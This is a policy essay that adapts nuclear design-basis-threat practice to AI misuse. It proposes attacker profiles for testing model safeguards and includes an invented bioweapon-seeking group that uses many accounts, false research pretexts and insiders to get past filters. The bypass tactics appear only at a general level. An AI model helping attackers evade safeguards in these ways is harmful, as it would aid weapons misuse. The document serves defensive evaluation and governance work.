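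Insider help, tactics and motivation are not among the six, and Zhang gives no explicit reason. The closest is the stated aim of classifying "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" in causing harm with AI. That aim would exclude motivation and tactics, which aren't capacities, but not an insider's access. Zhang does count an insider position as "privileged" infrastructure, in the same tier as a university laboratory. The profile would therefore record a biologist with a laboratory bench and an employee who can exempt an account from filters the same way, although they defeat quite different safeguards.

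Zhang's two worked examples, a "radicalized" graduate researcher and a "financially motivated" criminal group, reintroduce motivation. These descriptions include information that the six tiers can't represent, including whether the threat of arrest is likely to deter the attacker.

The examples do show why separate scales are more useful than a single label such as "moderately capable", which would fit both attackers without indicating what to test. The researcher knows microbiology, works alone in a shared university laboratory, has under $1,000 and will keep going for months. The five criminals are better with AI and have more money, but know less about their target and want results within a week. For the researcher, Zhang would test the model's help with planning, using participants with doctoral-level training. For the criminals, Zhang would test its help with finding out about a target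 over several sessions.

Tiers can still be misapplied. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, which matches "basic", but the profile lists "intermediate", the tier for people who run their own models. The criminals' profile lists their "intermediate" fluency as "advanced". Two evaluators could easily design different tests from the same example if one followed the description and the other followed the tier.

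Zhang wants developers to publish profiles in their frameworks and to explain, for each model, how its tests matched them. Outside auditors would check the match. A public registry would record the profiles before anyone knew the test results, so a developer couldn't choose afterward which kind of novice the tests were meant to cover.

### Attackers on a single scale

For the theft of model weights, RAND (2024) combines an attacker's attributes into five categories:

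- amateur attempts
- professional opportunistic efforts
- cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
- top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

The definitions cover staff, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. The professional opportunist, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with personal equipment, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

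Each category includes all the capacities of the ones below it, so a company can match its defences to the strongest category it wants to stop. RAND used interviews with 32 experts to score how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each category. Eight were probably infeasible for the lowest three categories but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company worried only about criminals could therefore skip the measures against those eight, much as a nuclear plant does not have to prepare for attackers beyond its design basis.

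RAND acknowledges that ranking attackers on a single scale is a simplification, since they differ in several ways. This is a bigger problem for misuse, where a patient student with no money can't be ranked above or below a rich criminal in a hurry.

*A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, by Li, Rowland and Hewes, reproduces an older scale from Sandia National Laboratories that has the same difficulty. The scale ranks cyber attackers in eight levels, with level 1 the most dangerous. Level 6 describes very few people with medium knowledge working for weeks to months. Level 7, ranked as less dangerous, describes tens of people with low knowledge working for months to years. Yet the larger and more patient group could well be more dangerous against a filter that occasionally lets a request through.

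Li and colleagues object instead that the scale leaves out knowledge of how a nuclear plant works. They propose three kinds of hacker: those who understand only ordinary computers, those who also understand industrial controls, and those who understand the plant's physical process as well. They assume that only the third kind could cause an unacceptable release of radiation. Defenders can also use the distinction to decide what to monitor, since network traffic may reveal the first kind, while the third may show up only in readings such as temperature and pressure.

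### Official guidance

Government guidance for developers has a place for an attacker profile but doesn't specify one. The risk model in AISI's example safety case relies on threat modelling for its assumptions about attackers. AISI expects developers to make different assumptions and set different thresholds.

AI 800-1, draft guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took its definition of a dangerous model from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that refers to lowering the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use weapons. The draft therefore started from the attacker's expertise, as the developers' frameworks do. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on the draft by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, recommends safety cases from developers of the most capable models and separate treatment for open-weight models. Its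 list of recommendations doesn't include a fuller description of the attacker.

### A profile on the IAEA's form

The table describes an invented group to show what a fuller description would add. It uses rows from the IAEA's form, leaving out those for weapons and explosives. The group consists of five people who want help with a known biological weapon. One is a microbiologist with access to a university laboratory, and none has tried to get past a model's safeguards before.

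| Row in the form | Entry | What it determines in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | five people | how many testers share what they learn |
| Intentions | a known biological weapon | which answers count as a failure |
| Willing to kill, willing to die | kill, yes; die, no; accept being identified only after the attack | how much credit identity checks get for deterrence |
| Pathway | ordinary accounts, some bought from resellers | which products and resellers to include |
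| Tools | 20 accounts, an open-weight model, a laboratory | how many accounts monitoring must connect; which steps the filter must withhold |
| Stealth or force | stealth, with a false research purpose | whether testers may pose as legitimate researchers |
| Technical skills | graduate microbiology; no practice with safeguards | whom to recruit as testers |
| Knowledge of the target | only what the developer has published | what testers learn about the safeguards in advance |
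| Funding | low, about $20,000 | testers' budget for accounts and computing |
| Insiders | one passive, at a vetted customer | whether to test what a customer's staff could reveal |
| Persistence | ten hours a week each for six months | length of the test; whether testers may replace closed accounts |

The figures for people and time make it possible to work out how much testing would be enough. Five people working ten hours a week for 26 weeks have 1,300 hours between them. By the calculation used for the Fable 5 tests, finding no general bypass in T hours still allows a discovery rate of up to about 3/T per hour. An attacker with H equally productive hours then has at most this chance of finding one:

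1 − e^(−3H/T)

To keep that chance below 10 per cent, T has to be about 28 times H. For this group, that means about 37,000 hours of testing without a success.

Few developers could pay for that, but the group has no practice with safeguards. If its members work at a twentieth of the testers' speed, their 1,300 hours are worth 65, and about 1,850 hours of testing would do. The longest published tests ran to thousands of hours, so they might be adequate for this group but would fall far short for five people as practised as the testers. The label "graduate microbiologist" fits both groups equally well. (A group that learned quickly would call for a longer test.)

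A developer would need several such profiles. This one does not cover a lone employee with an exempt account, for whom the hours spent testing the filter are irrelevant.

### How the US nuclear threat changed on its way to approval

The quality of a detailed profile depends on the process used to set it. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its design basis threat in April 2003. GAO found the process generally logical. Commission staff considered which groups had demonstrated a capability, where, how often and against what kind of target. The resulting threat included a larger attacking force with more weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb.

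After hearing from the nuclear industry and others, the staff dropped certain weapons from its original recommendations and decided against a still larger vehicle bomb. The industry had argued that some of the proposed capabilities were prohibitively expensive to defend against, or belonged to an enemy state, which the government should handle. Officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the objections. GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, given for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further and cited the same GAO report as evidence of "inappropriate influence".

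The commissioners then removed two more weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. They argued that a private guard force couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against these weapons, but they had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. Officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, though this was more or less what GAO wanted the criteria to do.

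This was a flaw in the profile, because a plant could have met every requirement and still been unprepared for the two weapons. But GAO could identify the change only because the staff had written down their recommendations. If they had described the threat only with a phrase such as "capable terrorists", an auditor would have had nothing to compare with the final version.

The Commission later changed its procedure. Its threat analysts now give senior management an initial assessment before they become responsible for collecting industry feedback, according to GAO. AI developers need this separation more, because a company that writes its own profile also pays for the safeguards. One team could write the profile before the product teams comment on it, and the company could record each entry it later weakened and why.

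GAO also found failures in execution. It observed one mock attack in which the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". In another lapse, guards may have learned about a planned scenario in advance.

The best-known failure of execution came on 28 July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They carried bolt cutters and spray paint. The Department of Energy's inspector general blamed unrepaired security equipment and a poor response to alarms. Y-12 was supposed to withstand a far stronger force, so adding attributes to its design basis threat would not have stopped the activists. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it tested its filter against a sophisticated team but left the filter switched off on one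 product.

A 2007 break-in at the Pelindaba nuclear research centre in South Africa is better evidence for detailed profiles. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) recounts that four gunmen spent 45 minutes inside while another four tried to enter from the opposite side. They disabled several layers of security so easily that it strongly suggested they had inside information. A profile that described only the gunmen's training would have missed the second team and the probable insider.

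### All users at once

A fair objection to the nuclear comparison is that testing a model against one attacker isn't enough to show whether it is safe. A nuclear site prepares for a single attack that will probably never come, but many people may attack a popular model's safeguards on the same day.

If each attacker of a given kind has a 0.1 per cent chance of defeating a safeguard, 5,000 independent attackers will succeed five times on average, and the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent. RAND gives the same warning about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation. AISI expects the number of people trying to evade a model's safeguards to grow while the model is in use.

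The IAEA's form has no row for the number of attackers who fit the description, and an AI profile needs one. A developer can then multiply that number by each attacker's chance of success and add up the results across profiles. For example, 5,000 novices with a 0.01 per cent chance each, 50 organised groups with 1 per cent each and two state-backed teams with 25 per cent each would contribute 0.5 expected successes per profile. A developer that planned only for the strongest attacker, as a nuclear site can, would overlook two thirds of the total.

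Attackers who share a reusable bypass don't succeed or fail independently. If all 5,000 attackers in the earlier example depended on one bypass with a 0.1 per cent chance of existing, the expected number of successes would still be five, but all 5,000 would succeed if the bypass existed and otherwise none would. The developer would then gain more from repairing bypasses quickly than from closing individual accounts.

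The number of attackers is also the entry developers have the least evidence about. The objection therefore isn't a reason to reject profiles, but it does mean that a complete profile depends on a number nobody knows well.

### Profiles built on little evidence

Nuclear profiles don't rest on much evidence either. GAO reported that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was very limited, so the Commission's staff relied on the size of terrorist cells worldwide to set the number of attackers. They rejected a larger number partly because a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it could act. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had nothing to contradict the staff's number but stressed how uncertain it was. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the most capable attackers than about the weaker ones, and many said that most attacks by well-resourced states never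 become public.

A developer that leaves an entry blank still assumes a value for it, because every test uses some number of hours and accounts. The developer can instead try a range of values and see which ones change the decision. In the worked profile, changing the assumption about practice with safeguards raised the necessary testing from 1,850 hours to 37,000. If doubling the group's budget made little difference, the developer could leave that figure rough and focus on finding out how practised real attackers are.

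Testing beyond the profile also helps. In the Commission's mock raids, the attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant that won might have been close to losing. By 2006 the Commission had approved a stronger attack as a voluntary option for plants that clearly won their first two raids. An AI developer could similarly add hours and accounts until the safeguard failed. A safeguard that held against 20 accounts but failed against 25 would leave little room for error in the profile, while one that failed only at 2,000 would leave plenty.

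Kirkham and Kuperman respond to thin evidence differently, by recommending one design basis threat for every site where an attack could be catastrophic. Three US agencies start from the same national intelligence but set different threats, so identical nuclear material can have different protection depending on who holds it. Kirkham and Kuperman argue that the government doesn't know enough to justify those differences. They also considered game theory, which would model attackers as choosing the best target, and concluded that it might do no better.

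Their argument applies quite well to AI. Two developers with equally capable models have little reason to assume different attackers, particularly as someone refused by one can try the other. Zhang asks only for a common vocabulary, which would still let developers disagree about which attackers matter. That would be easier to agree on, but the developer with the weakest assumptions about attackers would remain the easiest to exploit.

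Developers also lack a channel for receiving intelligence from government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which like them has no intelligence service, receives its information from other agencies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligence-sharing and access to government vetting of staff among the ways government and developers could work together voluntarily. Mitch and colleagues expect such voluntary arrangements to improve security less than enforced standards would, because they would cover only certain areas and only the companies that chose to take part.

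Attacks on reactors are so rare that nuclear analysts have to rely on evidence from attacks on other targets, whereas AI developers can study recorded attempts to get past their own safeguards. But those records leave out attackers nobody noticed, and they rarely show what happened outside the conversation. A government agency might know that a group has a laboratory, and a developer might know that a group has 20 accounts, without either realising that they are the same group.

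### Publishing a profile without helping attackers

Attackers can be wrong about a site's defences, and publishing what the site must defend against may correct them. Al-Qaeda considered crashing an aircraft into a nuclear plant as part of its original plan for September 2001. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, it dropped the idea because it mistakenly believed the airspace was restricted and the aircraft would be shot down. A public document explaining that plants did not have to stop aircraft could have removed the protection this mistake gave.

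In an AI misuse profile, the figures are the sensitive part. If a developer announced that it had tested its monitoring against an attacker with 20 accounts, an attacker would know to get more. Disclosing only that the profile specifies a number of accounts would reveal very little. The Commission does roughly the same with its design basis threat, publishing the general attributes and withholding the figures.

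However, GAO noted that the Commission's refusal to release details made it hard to reassure people who doubted the plants' security. GAO read the protected material and wrote both a classified report and a public one. The public version did not name the two weapons but revealed that the commissioners had removed them. An outside auditor could do the same for an AI developer by reading the full profile and reporting which rows are blank and which the company has weakened.

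Secrecy probably also protects an AI developer's figures for less time than those in a nuclear design basis threat, because an attacker can learn something about a model's limits by using it but can't rehearse a raid on a reactor.

### Keeping a profile up to date

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a list of the attacker's tools could be out of date well before the IAEA's suggested review at 12 to 18 months. A cyber attacker's skill rating can become outdated just as fast. Li and colleagues point out that ready-made malware lowers the knowledge, commitment and time needed for attacks that once required the most capable groups.

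More frequent reviews are possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already reviewing the threat twice a year, but by 2006 it had revised its design basis threat only twice since the late 1970s. Frequent revision also causes problems when defences take years to build. The Department of Energy revised its design basis threat four times between 2003 and 2008, and Kirkham and Kuperman found in 2013 that its sites still had to meet the 2003 version while they planned for the 2008 one.

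A developer can retrain a filter much faster than a plant can build a wall, so it can make use of more frequent revisions. It also doesn't have to revise every row at once. Group size, patience and willingness to be caught probably change slowly, so an annual review may be enough for them. The rows for tools and technical skills need review whenever a stronger open-weight model or an automated method of finding bypasses appears. Zhang proposes an audit whenever a developer changes its profiles and another for every new frontier model. The continued testing in AISI's example can show that a safeguard has weakened before anyone knows which entry in the profile was wrong.
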